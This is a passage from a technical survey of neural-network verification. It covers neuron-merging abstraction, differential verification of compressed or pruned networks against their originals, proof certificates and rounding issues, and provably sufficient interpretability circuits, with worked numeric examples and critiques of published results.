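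Their tool, NARv, removes the neuron with the smallest estimated value first and chooses whichever operation seems likely to lose less accuracy. They compared it with both versions of the earlier method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each of four perturbation sizes, with a limit of one hour per query. The smallest and largest perturbations gave these results:

| | NARv | Earlier method, cautious start | Earlier method, merging to saturation |
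|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, perturbation 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| Solved, perturbation 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |
| Average hidden neurons at the end, 0.01 | 271 | 860 | 828 |
| Average hidden neurons at the end, 0.04 | 229 | 884 | 684 |

NARv was also more than ten times faster on average at every perturbation size. Its final networks were 10% to 30% smaller than the original, which had 300 hidden neurons, while the earlier method's were more than twice the original size. Both methods' networks were far above the 104.4 neurons that Elboher and colleagues reported for robustness queries, perhaps because those queries were easier and had a longer time limit. The cautious start also solved more queries than merging to saturation at all four perturbation sizes, so the best starting point seems to depend on the queries.

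Liu and colleagues also tested larger networks. On an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, NARv with Marabou solved 20 of the 25 queries with the largest perturbation, compared with 7 for Marabou alone. For the smallest perturbation, abstraction made Marabou slower. Planet, a different verifier, solved all 25 largest-perturbation queries without abstraction, and took less time on average than NARv with Marabou. Changing the verifier therefore helped more on this network than adding abstraction, although abstraction also cut Planet's time by more than half. On a CIFAR-10 network with six hidden layers of 100 neurons, Planet alone solved 1 of 48 queries, and NARv with Planet solved 21.

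### The order of merges matters

Liu and colleagues show that the grouping of neurons doesn't fully determine an abstract network when merges affect neighbouring layers. Elboher and colleagues treat it as if it always does. Suppose a₁ and a₂ feed b₁ with weights 1 and 3, and b₂ with weights 4 and 1, and all four neurons are inc.

- Merging a₁ and a₂ first gives total weights of 4 to b₁ and 5 to b₂. Merging b₁ and b₂ then keeps the larger one, 5.
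- Merging b₁ and b₂ first keeps the larger weight from each neuron, 4 from a₁ and 3 from a₂. Merging a₁ and a₂ then adds these to give 7.

Both networks give a valid upper bound, but the first network's bound is tighter. The merge order also restricts refinement. If you start from the first network and separate only a₁ and a₂, the weights into the merged b neuron become 4 and 3. When a₁ and a₂ have equal values, their contribution rises from 5 to 7 times that value, so this refinement makes the network less accurate. Liu and colleagues avoid this by recording the dependencies between merges and undoing a merge only when no remaining merge depends on it.

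### Reusing earlier work

After each refinement, the methods described so far verify the new abstract network from scratch, although it differs from the last one by only a few neurons. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) reuses some of the earlier results. Suppose a verifier checks a ReLU's active and inactive states separately, and proves that no counterexample exists when a merged inc neuron is active. If a later refinement splits that neuron into v₁ and v₂, the verifier can skip the case where both are active.

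This is sound because the merged neuron is active whenever both of its parts are, and the merged network's output is at least as high as the refined network's. Any counterexample in the skipped case would therefore also be a counterexample in the case already ruled out. The merged neuron is active whenever either part is, so by the same argument the verifier could also skip the cases where only one part is active. In both versions, the verifier must have made matching assumptions about the other neurons in the two searches.

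On 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, reusing results reduced timeouts from 125 to 102 and the number of search states by 21.5%. Bookkeeping took nearly a tenth of the running time. The technique also requires changes inside the verifier, whereas the basic refinement loop works with any verifier that returns counterexamples.

### Raising the limit along with the output

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) adjusts the property as well as the network to try to avoid spurious counterexamples. In its example, the input x is between 20 and 21, and the network computes 3·ReLU(10x) + 4·ReLU(x), which is 34x on this domain. Merging the two hidden neurons gives an abstract network that computes 7·ReLU(10x), or 70x. The property is that the output never exceeds 800. The original network satisfies it, with outputs between 680 and 714, but the abstract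 network's outputs are between 1,400 and 1,470.

The abstract network's output is always at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original's. If the abstract network's output never exceeds 800 + 686 = 1,486, the original's can't exceed 800. The abstract network's highest output is 1,470, so this proves the property without any refinement.

But the calculation uses 714 as an upper bound on the original network's output, and that bound proves the property by itself. The same is true whenever this method raises the limit and then finds a proof. The new limit is the old limit, plus the abstract network's lower bound, minus the original's upper bound. The abstract network's output can't be below its lower bound, so it can stay within the new limit only if the original's upper bound was already within the old limit.

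Cohen and colleagues report that their tool finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu and three MNIST networks, compared with 1,618 without the adjusted limit, and they credit the adjustment for the difference. Given the argument above, the gain probably came mostly from computing good bounds on the original network. Their comparison of bounding methods fits this explanation. With the loosest bounds, the tool finished 397 ACAS Xu queries, the same number as without the adjustment, and with the bounds that worked best it finished 851. Testing those bounds without abstraction would show how much the rest of the method contributes.

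Bounding the difference between the two networks directly would avoid the problem. In the example, the difference is 36x, which is at least 720 on this domain, and finding it doesn't require an upper bound on the original's output.

### Grouping neurons by their values

The methods above choose which neurons can merge by whether they push a single output up or down. *DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020), the sampling tool that Chau and colleagues compared with LiNNA, doesn't require extra copies or a single output. It runs the samples through the network, lists each neuron's values, and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group neurons whose lists are close. One neuron represents each group and takes over the others' outgoing weights. The abstract network's output may be above or below the original's, so a proof about the abstract network applies to the original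 only if it allows for the error.

To transfer a proof, they widen the range that a verifier computes for each neuron by the distance between that neuron and its group's representative. They tested this on an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons, using an incomplete verifier called DeepPoly to check robustness around 200 images:

| Neurons removed | Images with a transferred proof | Time |
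|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 197 (proved directly) | 48 min |
| 14.7% | 195 | 36 min |
| 18.1% | 63 | 35 min |
| 19.4% | 0 | 34 min |

Removing a few more neurons saved almost no time but made the widened ranges too loose to prove anything.

The transfer also has a gap, because Ashok and colleagues measure the distance between neurons only on the sample inputs, while a robustness proof has to cover every input near an image. Suppose the only sample is x = 1, and two neurons compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(2x − 1). Both equal 1 there, so the measured distance is 0. For x between 0.9 and 1.1, their sum ranges from 1.7 to 2.3, but merging them gives 2·ReLU(x), which ranges only from 1.8 to 2.2. A sound transfer would need a bound on the distance over the whole region, so the results in the table aren't strict proofs about the original network.

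LiNNA replaces a neuron with a combination of several others. To refine the smaller network, Chau and colleagues look for inputs that it labels differently from the original, then restore removed neurons until the labels match. In MNIST networks with half their neurons removed, the most thorough of their three search methods typically had to restore only one or two neurons per image. With the simplest method, removing too many neurons and then restoring some gave better test accuracy than reducing the network directly to the same size. Restoring neurons this way repairs individual inputs but doesn't prove that the labels match on all others.

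### Replacing neurons with intervals

*Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023), by Ladner and Althoff, also merges neurons with similar values, but uses bounds that hold for every input in a given region, such as one image with a small amount of noise. Neurons for neighbouring pixels often have similar values in such a region, so the method can merge many of them.

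The abstract network accounts for the error by computing with intervals instead of single numbers. Suppose two neurons always lie between 0.9 and 1 in the region, and they feed the next neuron with weights 2 and −3. Their combined contribution is between 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 1 = −1.2 and 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.9 = −0.7. The abstract network can drop both neurons and add this interval to the next neuron's bias. The interval may be wider than necessary, but it always contains the true contribution.

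The method produces a range for each output that contains the original network's value. Because this guarantee is two-sided and covers all outputs at once, the method doesn't need to split neurons into classes or reduce the property to a single output. It also works for convolutional networks, the usual design for images. Like Freeze, it depends on bounds for a particular region, so a different region requires a new abstract network.

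*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction to find sets of input features that provably determine a classification, and refines the network by merging fewer neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) combines the same construction with proof certificates.

### Why an abstract network can't replace the original

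The guarantees differ in what they cover:

| Method | What replaces the removed neurons | Guarantee about the original's output | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues | A neuron with a higher or lower value | Never above the abstract output | One property |
| Liu and colleagues | The same, or a constant | Never above the abstract output | One property and input domain |
| Ashok and colleagues | One neuron from a group with similar values | Within an error bound | The sample inputs |
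| Chau and colleagues | A combination of other neurons | Within an error bound | Inputs on which each replacement stays close |
| Ladner and Althoff | An interval | Inside the abstract output range | One input region |

A network with only a one-sided guarantee is useful for proving a property of the original network, but it would make a poor controller or classifier. The one-neuron network in the example outputs 48 where the original outputs 25. That is close enough to prove that the original never exceeds 50, but 48 is a poor estimate of 25.

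An abstract ACAS Xu network may not produce the scores that the aircraft needs. The methods of Elboher and Liu require a single output, so they build the property into the network. For example, to check whether score y₂ can exceed y₁ or y₃, they add neurons that compute ReLU(y₂ − y₁) + ReLU(y₂ − y₃), which is positive exactly when y₂ exceeds at least one of the other two. The merges are safe only for that output, so checking a different advisory requires a new split into inc and dec neurons and a new abstract network. Chau and colleagues make the same criticism, that the earlier abstraction can't be reused for other properties.

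DeepAbstract's smaller networks keep all the original outputs, and Ashok and colleagues suggest using them as replacements for the originals. One MNIST network with six hidden layers of 1,000 neurons lost 61.7% of its neurons and only 0.01 percentage points of test accuracy. DeepPoly then verified the smaller network in under 21 minutes, after failing to finish the original within an hour. But that proof covers only the smaller network, and the evidence that it resembles the original comes from test images. In the experiment with 300 neurons per layer, DeepPoly proved that the network with 19.4% of its neurons removed was robust around 196 of the 200 images, yet none of those proofs transferred to the original.

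## Proving that a compressed network matches its original

Engineers can also first compress a network by any method, even one that offers no guarantee, and then prove how far the result can deviate from the original. DeepAbstract's smaller networks lacked such a proof.

A two-copy query expresses the question, but ordinary verifiers handle it poorly. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tried two verifiers on the easiest case, two identical copies of a network. ReluVal timed out after several hours, and DeepPoly can't prove that the copies agree however long it runs.

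### Following the difference through the layers

These verifiers fail because they make little use of the fact that both copies receive the same input. Suppose one network computes 2.1x and the other 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The difference is 0.1x, which never exceeds 0.1 in size. But the separate ranges are [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2], and subtracting one from the other gives [−4.1, 4.1]. This range includes the case where 2.1x is at its highest while 2x is at its lowest, which can't happen. A verifier can avoid the problem by carrying formulas in x instead of ranges, but it has to approximate at every ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, and each approximation loses some information about how the two copies' values are related.

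Differential verification bounds the difference directly. It pairs each neuron with its counterpart and computes a range for δ = h − h′, where h is the neuron's value in the original network and h′ its value in the compressed one. At the inputs, δ is 0. For a connection with weight w in the original and w′ in the compressed network, the difference it passes on is

wh − w′h′ = (w − w′)h + w′δ.

The first term is the difference that the change in weight creates, and the second is the difference carried over from earlier layers. Summing both terms over all incoming connections and adding any change in bias gives the difference before the ReLU. After the ReLU, the difference lies between 0 and its value before the ReLU.

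Take a network with one input between −1 and 1 and two hidden neurons, and compress it by rounding its weights to whole numbers:

| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | a = max(0, 2.1x) | a′ = max(0, 2x) |
| Second hidden neuron | b = max(0, −0.9x) | b′ = max(0, −x) |
| Output | y = 3a − 2.2b | y′ = 3a′ − 2b′ |

Analysed separately, y lies between −1.98 and 6.3 and y′ between −2 and 6, so the difference could be anything from −7.98 to 8.3.

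The differential method first bounds the difference between the paired hidden neurons. Before the ReLU, this difference is 0.1x for both pairs, so it lies in [−0.1, 0.1], and it stays in that range after the ReLU. The first pair has the same outgoing weight in both networks and contributes 3 × [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.3, 0.3] to the output difference. For the second pair, the weight changes by −0.2, so the contribution is −0.2 × [0, 0.9] − 2 × [−0.1, 0.1] = [−0.38, 0.2]. The total is [−0.68, 0.5], about 14 times narrower than the range from the separate analysis.

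The true range is [0, 0.3]. The rest of the slack comes from the neurons switching at x = 0, and splitting the domain there removes it. For positive x, the second neuron is off in both networks and the difference is 0.3x. For negative x, the first neuron is off in both and the difference is −0.02x.

### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

ReluDiff applies this method to whole networks. Each neuron in a pair may be always on, always off or switching, and the tool has a rule for each of the nine combinations. If the final range is too wide, ReluDiff tests some sample inputs for a violation. If it finds none, it splits the input range that seems to affect the difference between the networks most and tries again. It takes under a second to prove that two identical networks agree, because every weight difference is 0 and so δ stays at 0.

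Paulsen and colleagues compressed 49 networks by shortening their weights from 32 bits to 16. With a limit of 30 minutes per problem, their verifier, ReluDiff, solved 745 of 842 problems, while the better of the two ordinary verifiers solved 413. On one ACAS Xu property, ReluDiff examined 66,000 sub-domains, while ReluVal examined more than 66 million. On the largest network, an MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, ReluDiff solved only 22 of 100 problems when every pixel could vary by 3 of its 255 grey levels.

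These tests used only mild compression. A 16-bit number has about three significant digits, so the two networks were almost the same, and deleting neurons usually changes a network far more. The proofs also bound the change in only one score, that of the target label, to 0.05 for ACAS Xu and 1 for MNIST. They don't rule out a different predicted label, because another score could change by more.

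When a neuron may switch, ReluDiff often has to replace δ with a fixed range, which loses the information that several differences depend on the same input. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) keeps a formula in terms of the input instead. In the example, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0.05x − 0.05 and 0.05x + 0.05 for both pairs. The output multiplies one pair's difference by 3 and the other's by −2, so part of the dependence on x cancels. The final range is [−0.48, 0.3], and its upper end is now exact.

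NeuroDiff also introduces new variables, each standing for the unknown difference at one switching neuron. If that difference reaches the output by two routes with opposite signs, the variable partly cancels, and so does the error it carries. Each extra variable slows the calculation, so NeuroDiff adds them mainly in the early layers, where errors have the most room to grow. NeuroDiff's developers show the effect of each step on a network with two hidden layers of two neurons:

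| Method | Range for the difference |
|---|---|
| Each network analysed separately | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| Formulas in place of fixed ranges | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| Formulas and new variables | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On ACAS Xu with a tolerance of 0.01, the results table shows that NeuroDiff solved 138 of 143 problems and an improved ReluDiff solved 91. On the large MNIST network, with 24 randomly chosen pixels free to take any value, NeuroDiff solved 99 of 100 and ReluDiff solved 1. When every pixel could vary by 8 grey levels, a single pass of NeuroDiff gave an average bound of 1.30 on the change in score, compared with 3.80 for ReluDiff. The formulas alone gave 2.39 and the variables alone gave 3.77, so the variables help little here without the formulas.

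### When only the label has to match

Teuber and colleagues take their definition of the same-label guarantee from a 2020 paper by Büning and colleagues. *Geometric Path Enumeration*, from 2021, tracked the sets of values that both networks can reach, but it relied heavily on linear programming and did not use the similarity between the two networks' weights.

In the worst case, none of these comparisons is easier than verifying a single network. The proof that the same-label problem is coNP-complete turns a query about one network into two networks whose labels differ on some input exactly when the query is satisfiable. However, differential verification exploits similarity between the two networks, which such results don't assume.

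Teuber and colleagues built a differential tool called VeryDiff. It represents each neuron's possible values as a constant plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. The two networks and their difference share these unknowns, so common parts can cancel. For ε-equivalence, VeryDiff's median speedup over other tools was more than tenfold in eight of nine comparisons. For the same-label guarantee, tracking the difference didn't help.

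Suppose, for example, that class A's lead over class B changes by at most 0.3 between the two networks. If A is barely ahead in the original, it could trail B by almost 0.3 in the compressed network, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the label stays the same. If A leads by at least 0.6 in the original, it still leads by at least 0.3 in the compressed network, and the label doesn't change.

Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same label only where the original network is confident. A classifier usually turns its scores into confidences that add up to 1, with a function called softmax. If the top class has confidence p, every other class has at most 1 − p. Under softmax, the ratio of two confidences is e raised to the difference between the scores, so the top score must lead every other score by at least

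ln(p / (1 − p)).

When a softmax classifier gives a label 90% confidence, that label's score leads every other score by at least about 2.2. At 99% confidence, the lead is at least about 4.6. If a compressed network is ε-equivalent to the original with ε = 1, meaning that no score differs by more than 1, then both networks must choose the same label wherever the original's lead is more than 2. This covers every input that the original classifies with more than about 88% confidence.

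The verifier uses the required lead in place of the softmax function, which makes the conditions linear but also admits inputs below the confidence threshold. With ten classes, a top score that leads each of the others by exactly 2.2 has a confidence of only 50%, yet a proof for 90% confidence has to cover it. A successful proof is still sound, but an attempt may fail because of an input that the guarantee doesn't need to cover.

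VeryDiff certified more than four times as many of these confidence-based queries as α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier. The test networks included pruned ones that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and on these the median speedup was more than 300-fold. Teuber and colleagues consider the restriction to confident inputs necessary on large domains, because pruning almost always changes some labels. The guarantee covers only inputs on which the original network is confident, so the compressed network may choose a different label with high confidence where the original is unsure.

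### Certifying most inputs instead of all

A proof that two networks differ by at most ε on every input in a domain fails if they differ by more on even one. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) instead certifies that the bound holds on a stated share of the domain, such as 99.99%.

SimCert first matches the neurons of the two networks, because differential verification needs a counterpart for every neuron and pruning leaves some without one. Zero-padding fills each gap with a dummy neuron whose value is always 0, so the difference there is the original neuron's value. If we delete b from the original network in the earlier example and change nothing else, y − y′ is −2.2b, which lies between −1.98 and 0.

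Li and colleagues overstate the novelty of their work when they say that earlier differential verifiers can't handle pruned networks. NeuroDiff's developers had already noted that their tool can represent a removed neuron by setting its incoming weights to 0, and Li and colleagues themselves use NeuroDiff as a baseline on pruned networks. Their padding algorithm also copies the original weights into the pruned network, which is correct only if the network hasn't been retrained since pruning. Engineers usually do retrain pruned networks, and the calculation then has to include the weight differences again.

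SimCert then finds two linear formulas that enclose the difference between the outputs. It treats the inputs as independent random numbers and bounds the probability that either formula leaves the range from −ε to ε. The older method it builds on, PROVEN, uses Hoeffding's inequality, while SimCert uses Bernstein's. Both limit the probability that a random quantity exceeds its mean by t or more:

- **Hoeffding:** at most exp(−2t² / K²), where K is the width of the quantity's range.
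- **Bernstein:** at most exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)), where σ² is its variance and M is the furthest it can be from its mean.

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of a quantity, so its bound is no tighter when the quantity usually stays near its mean. Li and colleagues expect the difference between a network and its compressed version to behave this way.

In the example, x is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the difference lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality certifies at least 13.9% of inputs and Bernstein's at least 23.6%. Calculating directly from the formulas certifies at least 77.8%, because the upper one never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one stays above −0.5 whenever x is above −0.556. This calculation is easy with a single input variable, and the inequalities are more useful when there are many.

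In their ACAS Xu experiments, Li and colleagues measured the gap between the lower and upper bounds on the share of inputs within the tolerance. Bernstein's inequality gave a narrower gap for most networks at a tolerance of 0.1 and for nearly all of them at 0.01.

The image tests measured the certified radius, which is how far selected pixels can vary from their values in a given image before the guarantee fails. The MNIST tests varied 15 pixels, whose values run from 0 to 1. For a 99.99% share, the average radius rose from 0.021 with PROVEN to 0.032 (about 8 grey levels) with SimCert on a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons, and from 0.012 to 0.017 on a network with four.

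The CIFAR-10 network was the largest, with five layers of 2,048 neurons. Li and colleagues pruned it by up to 15% and varied 30 randomly chosen pixels out of 1,024:

| Share pruned | Tolerance ε | Radius for all inputs (NeuroDiff) | Radius for 99.99% (PROVEN) | Radius for 99.99% (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
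| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

SimCert's radius is 7.0% to 12.5% larger than PROVEN's and 8.7% to 20.0% larger than NeuroDiff's. The tolerance rises with the amount of pruning, so the table doesn't show the effect of pruning alone.

Exempting one input in 10,000 therefore extends the radius by at most a fifth. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the inputs are chosen, because the one-in-10,000 figure applies to pixel values drawn at random. An attacker could search for the exempt inputs, and real images might include more of them than random ones do.

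### Reusing the original's proof

Sometimes the user only needs the compressed network to keep one property of the original. *MUC-G4* (Li and Li, 2025) checks for that property by reusing the proof that the original has it. This check doesn't show whether the networks agree in other respects, but it can succeed even if their outputs differ a lot.

The original proof is a tree. Each branch fixes some neurons as active or inactive and ends in either a counterexample or a contradiction, which shows that the branch contains no counterexample. Suppose the verifier reaches a contradiction on a branch that assumes neurons 1 and 2 are inactive and neuron 3 is active. MUC-G4 then looks for assumptions it can drop while keeping the contradiction. If the contradiction needs only neuron 1 to be inactive, MUC-G4 records that assumption alone, which rules out every branch that contains it. A set of contradictory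 assumptions from which none can be dropped is called a minimal unsat core.

MUC-G4 checks whether each core still leads to a contradiction in the compressed network. If one doesn't, the tool searches only the part of the tree that the core had ruled out for the original. If the original violated the property, the tool starts at the branch with the old counterexample and searches outwards.

Li and Li tested this on quantised ACAS Xu networks, whose weights had lower precision, and on small MNIST networks that had lost 20% of their connections:

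| | Quantised ACAS Xu | Pruned MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons | 300 | 20 to 200 |
| How well the old proofs held up | At least 90% of the cores still valid in every proof | At least 80% of the cores still valid in 47.2% of proofs |
| Average speedup | 14.1 times | 9.2 times |

For 16.7% of the MNIST proofs, at most a fifth of the cores survived, and three problems took much longer with the old proof than without it. Pruning seems to change which neurons are active together more than quantisation does. Li and Li measured the speedups against their own basic solver to isolate the effect of reuse. They concede that overall performance may not be satisfactory, and suggest combining the method with a faster verifier.

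### Who checks the verifier

All these guarantees assume that the verifier works correctly. A sound algorithm can still have a faulty implementation, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* notes that bugs occasionally undermine verifiers. It also cites Jia and Rinard (2021) on exploiting verified networks through floating-point errors.

Most proofs about networks treat weights and values as real numbers, but computers round almost every result. A verifier that doesn't account for its own rounding may compute a range that is slightly too narrow. ReluDiff avoids this by rounding the lower end of a range down and the upper end up, so the true value stays inside.

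Careful rounding in the verifier doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Merging neurons changes how the network groups its sums, so two networks that are exactly equivalent on paper can produce slightly different outputs on a computer, and the label may change if the top two scores are almost equal. To cover the deployed networks, a proof would need to bound the rounding error in each and add both bounds to ε.

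Proof certificates guard against bugs in the verifier. A SAT answer is easy to check, because anyone can run the network on the input the verifier found. An UNSAT answer needs a record of the reasoning, which a simpler program can check. The verifier Marabou can produce this record as a tree with a branch for each case it considered. In a fully split branch, all the constraints are linear, and a weighted sum of them is enough to show a contradiction. For example, the query whether max(0, −x) can reach 0.01 on [0, 1] requires both −x ≥ 0.01 and x ≥ 0. Adding these gives 0 ≥ 0.01, which is impossible.

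A certificate's tree can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and producing it means turning off some of the verifier's optimisations. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* proposes to shorten certificates by proving the property on a smaller abstract network. The certificate then combines a proof that the abstract network's output range always contains the original's output with a proof that the abstract network has the property.

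The abstract networks come from Ladner and Althoff's method, which replaces merged neurons with an interval. In the paper's example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11], and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. Their combined contribution is [−0.55, −0.45], which is added to the output neuron's bias. A checker can repeat this multiplication and confirm that all other weights are unchanged, using exact arithmetic if necessary. Marabou can treat the interval as an extra input that can take any value in that range, so its existing certificates cover the second part.

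The same example shows why a machine should do the checking. The two remaining neurons contribute −5 × [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2], and the paper gives the output range as [−0.05, 0.45]. Multiplying a range by a negative number swaps its ends, so the correct range is [−0.25, 0.65].

The proposal has no implementation yet, so the expected savings are untested. It also covers proofs that a network has a property, whereas a compressed network needs a certificate that it matches its original. Marabou could in principle produce one from a two-copy query, but this would be slower than tracking the difference between the networks directly.

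## Finding the part of a network that provably suffices for a behaviour

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a network does in terms of its individual components. They often look for a circuit, a subset of the components that produces a particular behaviour, such as recognising a crocodile. The components may be neurons or larger units, such as the filters in an image network, each of which applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image. If a circuit provably suffices for a behaviour, everything outside it is redundant for that behaviour, even if other behaviours depend on it.

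### Patching, and why samples are not enough

Researchers test a circuit by running the network with all other components held at substitute values, a method called patching. The circuit passes if the output barely changes. Zero patching sets the other components to 0, which has the same effect as deleting them. This can mislead because some components are never 0 in normal use, so the output may change only because the substitute value is unusual. Mean patching uses each component's average value over a set of inputs, and other schemes copy the values from a run on a different input.

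These tests use a finite set of inputs, and a circuit that passes on all of them may fail on inputs very close to them. Suppose a network computes max(0, x) + 40 × max(0, x − 1), and researchers test it only at x = 1. The second neuron is 0 there, so a circuit with just the first neuron matches the network exactly. But the circuit's output is 0.4 too low at x = 1.01 and 2 too low at x = 1.05.

### Two guarantees and how a verifier certifies them

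In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the samples with proofs over small neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. They call a circuit input-robust if its output stays within a set tolerance of the full network's for every input in these neighbourhoods. They compute the circuit's output with the components outside it held at fixed values, such as 0. With a tolerance of 0.5, the one-neuron circuit in the example is input-robust for x from 0.99 to 1.01, but not from 0.95 to 1.05.

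A verifier can certify that a circuit suffices for a behaviour by comparing the full network with a copy in which every component outside the circuit is fixed. Hadad and colleagues call this two-copy query a siamese encoding. If those components are fixed at zero (zero patching), the circuit is a pruned network, so the differential verifiers built for compressed networks could in principle answer the same query.

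Their other guarantee concerns the values substituted for components outside the circuit. A circuit is patching-robust if its output on a chosen input x stays within the tolerance when those components take the values they would have on any input z in a neighbourhood. The encoding again uses two copies, but the full network receives z while the circuit receives x. Extra connections carry the outside components' values from the full network into the circuit's copy. The verifier varies z and compares the circuit's output with the full network's known output on x.

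A circuit can pass the patching test without being input-robust under zero patching. Suppose a neuron outside the circuit always outputs 5 and feeds the output with weight 1. Replacing the neuron's value with 0 shifts the output by 5, so the circuit is not input-robust at a tolerance of 2. The patching test allows only values the neuron can take. Here the only such value is 5, so the output does not change and the circuit passes.

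Patching robustness becomes trivial as the neighbourhood shrinks. If z can only equal x, the outside components keep their original values and every circuit passes, including one with no components. In one of Hadad and colleagues' runs, the search returned an empty circuit, which they excluded from the results. If a circuit passes on a small neighbourhood, this therefore shows only that small changes in the outside components don't matter, which doesn't imply that the network could work without them.

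### Four kinds of minimal circuit

Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they expect them to be easier to interpret, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, are each 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR of six components, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1:

- v₁ = x₂
- v₂ = v₃ = x₁
- v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂
- v₆ = x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0

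Equal components cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. A circuit works if the XOR of its own components is also x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a working circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks it | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller part of it works | v₂, v₄ |
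| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit in the network has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ is not subset-minimal, because removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which works alone. The paper gives v₁ to v₅ as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit and describes it as not minimal in any stricter sense. But removing any one of those five components breaks the circuit, so it is also locally minimal. The full set of six is a better example, because it is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, since v₆ can be removed without any effect.

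The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} have no components in common, yet each computes the output exactly. A proof that one of them suffices therefore doesn't show that the network's behaviour depends on that circuit alone. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that certifying a circuit doesn't show that it is the only correct one.

### When greedy removal is enough

The usual search is greedy. It starts with the whole network and tries removing each component once, typically working backwards from the output, and leaves a component out if the remaining circuit passes the test. Repeating these passes until no component can be removed guarantees a locally minimal circuit. A binary search removes components in large blocks, which is much faster but only guarantees a quasi-minimal circuit. For 72 components, a single greedy pass takes 72 tests, repeated passes take up to 2,628,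 and a binary search takes about 7.

Greedy removal can stop while the network still contains neurons that could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues give the example ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with x from 0 to 1 and three hidden neurons, one for each term. Removing any one neuron changes the output, so the search keeps all three, even though removing both ReLU terms together would leave the output unchanged. Lahav and Katz faced the opposite problem, with neurons that could each be removed alone but not together.

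The search can't get stuck this way if the test is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Suppose the search ended with a circuit that contained a smaller passing circuit. When the search tried to remove a component that the smaller circuit lacks, the remaining components still included the whole smaller circuit. They would therefore have passed the test, by monotonicity, and the search would have removed the component. So one greedy pass produces a subset-minimal circuit.

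Zero patching is not monotonic, because adding a component to a circuit that passes can make it fail. In the last example, the neuron for x passes alone, but adding the first ReLU gives 2x, which fails. Hadad and colleagues instead test input and patching robustness together, with a patching neighbourhood that contains the input neighbourhood. Moving a component into the circuit then replaces a range of substitute values with the component's own value, which the range already included, so there should be fewer ways to fail.

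The proof also requires that any combination of component values taken from different inputs could be produced by a single input. Ordinary networks rarely meet this condition. The first layer's values determine the second layer's, so combining first-layer values from one input with second-layer values from another usually gives a combination that no single input can produce.

The condition can also fail within a layer. In the three-neuron example, no input makes one ReLU(x) equal 1 and the other 0. The neuron for x passes the combined test on its own, because both ReLUs take their values from the same z and cancel. Adding only one ReLU to the circuit breaks the cancellation, so the test is not monotonic and the greedy search again keeps all three neurons. For ordinary networks, subset-minimality therefore depends on an assumption that may be false. Timeouts weaken the guarantee further, because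 a component stays in the circuit whenever the verifier fails to prove that it can be removed.

### A lower bound on circuit size

If the test is monotonic, it also gives a lower bound on the size of the smallest passing circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose joint removal makes the full network fail. Every passing circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. If a circuit contained none, it would lie within the failing remainder, so by monotonicity it would fail too.

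Suppose the network fails after removing component a, or after removing both b and c, but not after removing only b or only c. A passing circuit must then contain a and at least one of b and c, so it has at least two components. If a verifier proves that a and b suffice, they form a smallest possible circuit.

A hitting set contains at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a smallest passing circuit. If only some of the blocking sets are known, the size of the smallest hitting set for those is still a lower bound on the size of that circuit. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-complete, but modern solvers can often do it. Finding the blocking sets takes more work. Hadad and colleagues tested groups of up to three neurons in a network with 34, which requires up to 6,579 verification queries per image.

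They did this for 50 MNIST images. No greedy circuit was smaller than its lower bound, and some matched it. But without monotonicity, even a match doesn't prove that no smaller circuit exists.

### Results for certified circuits

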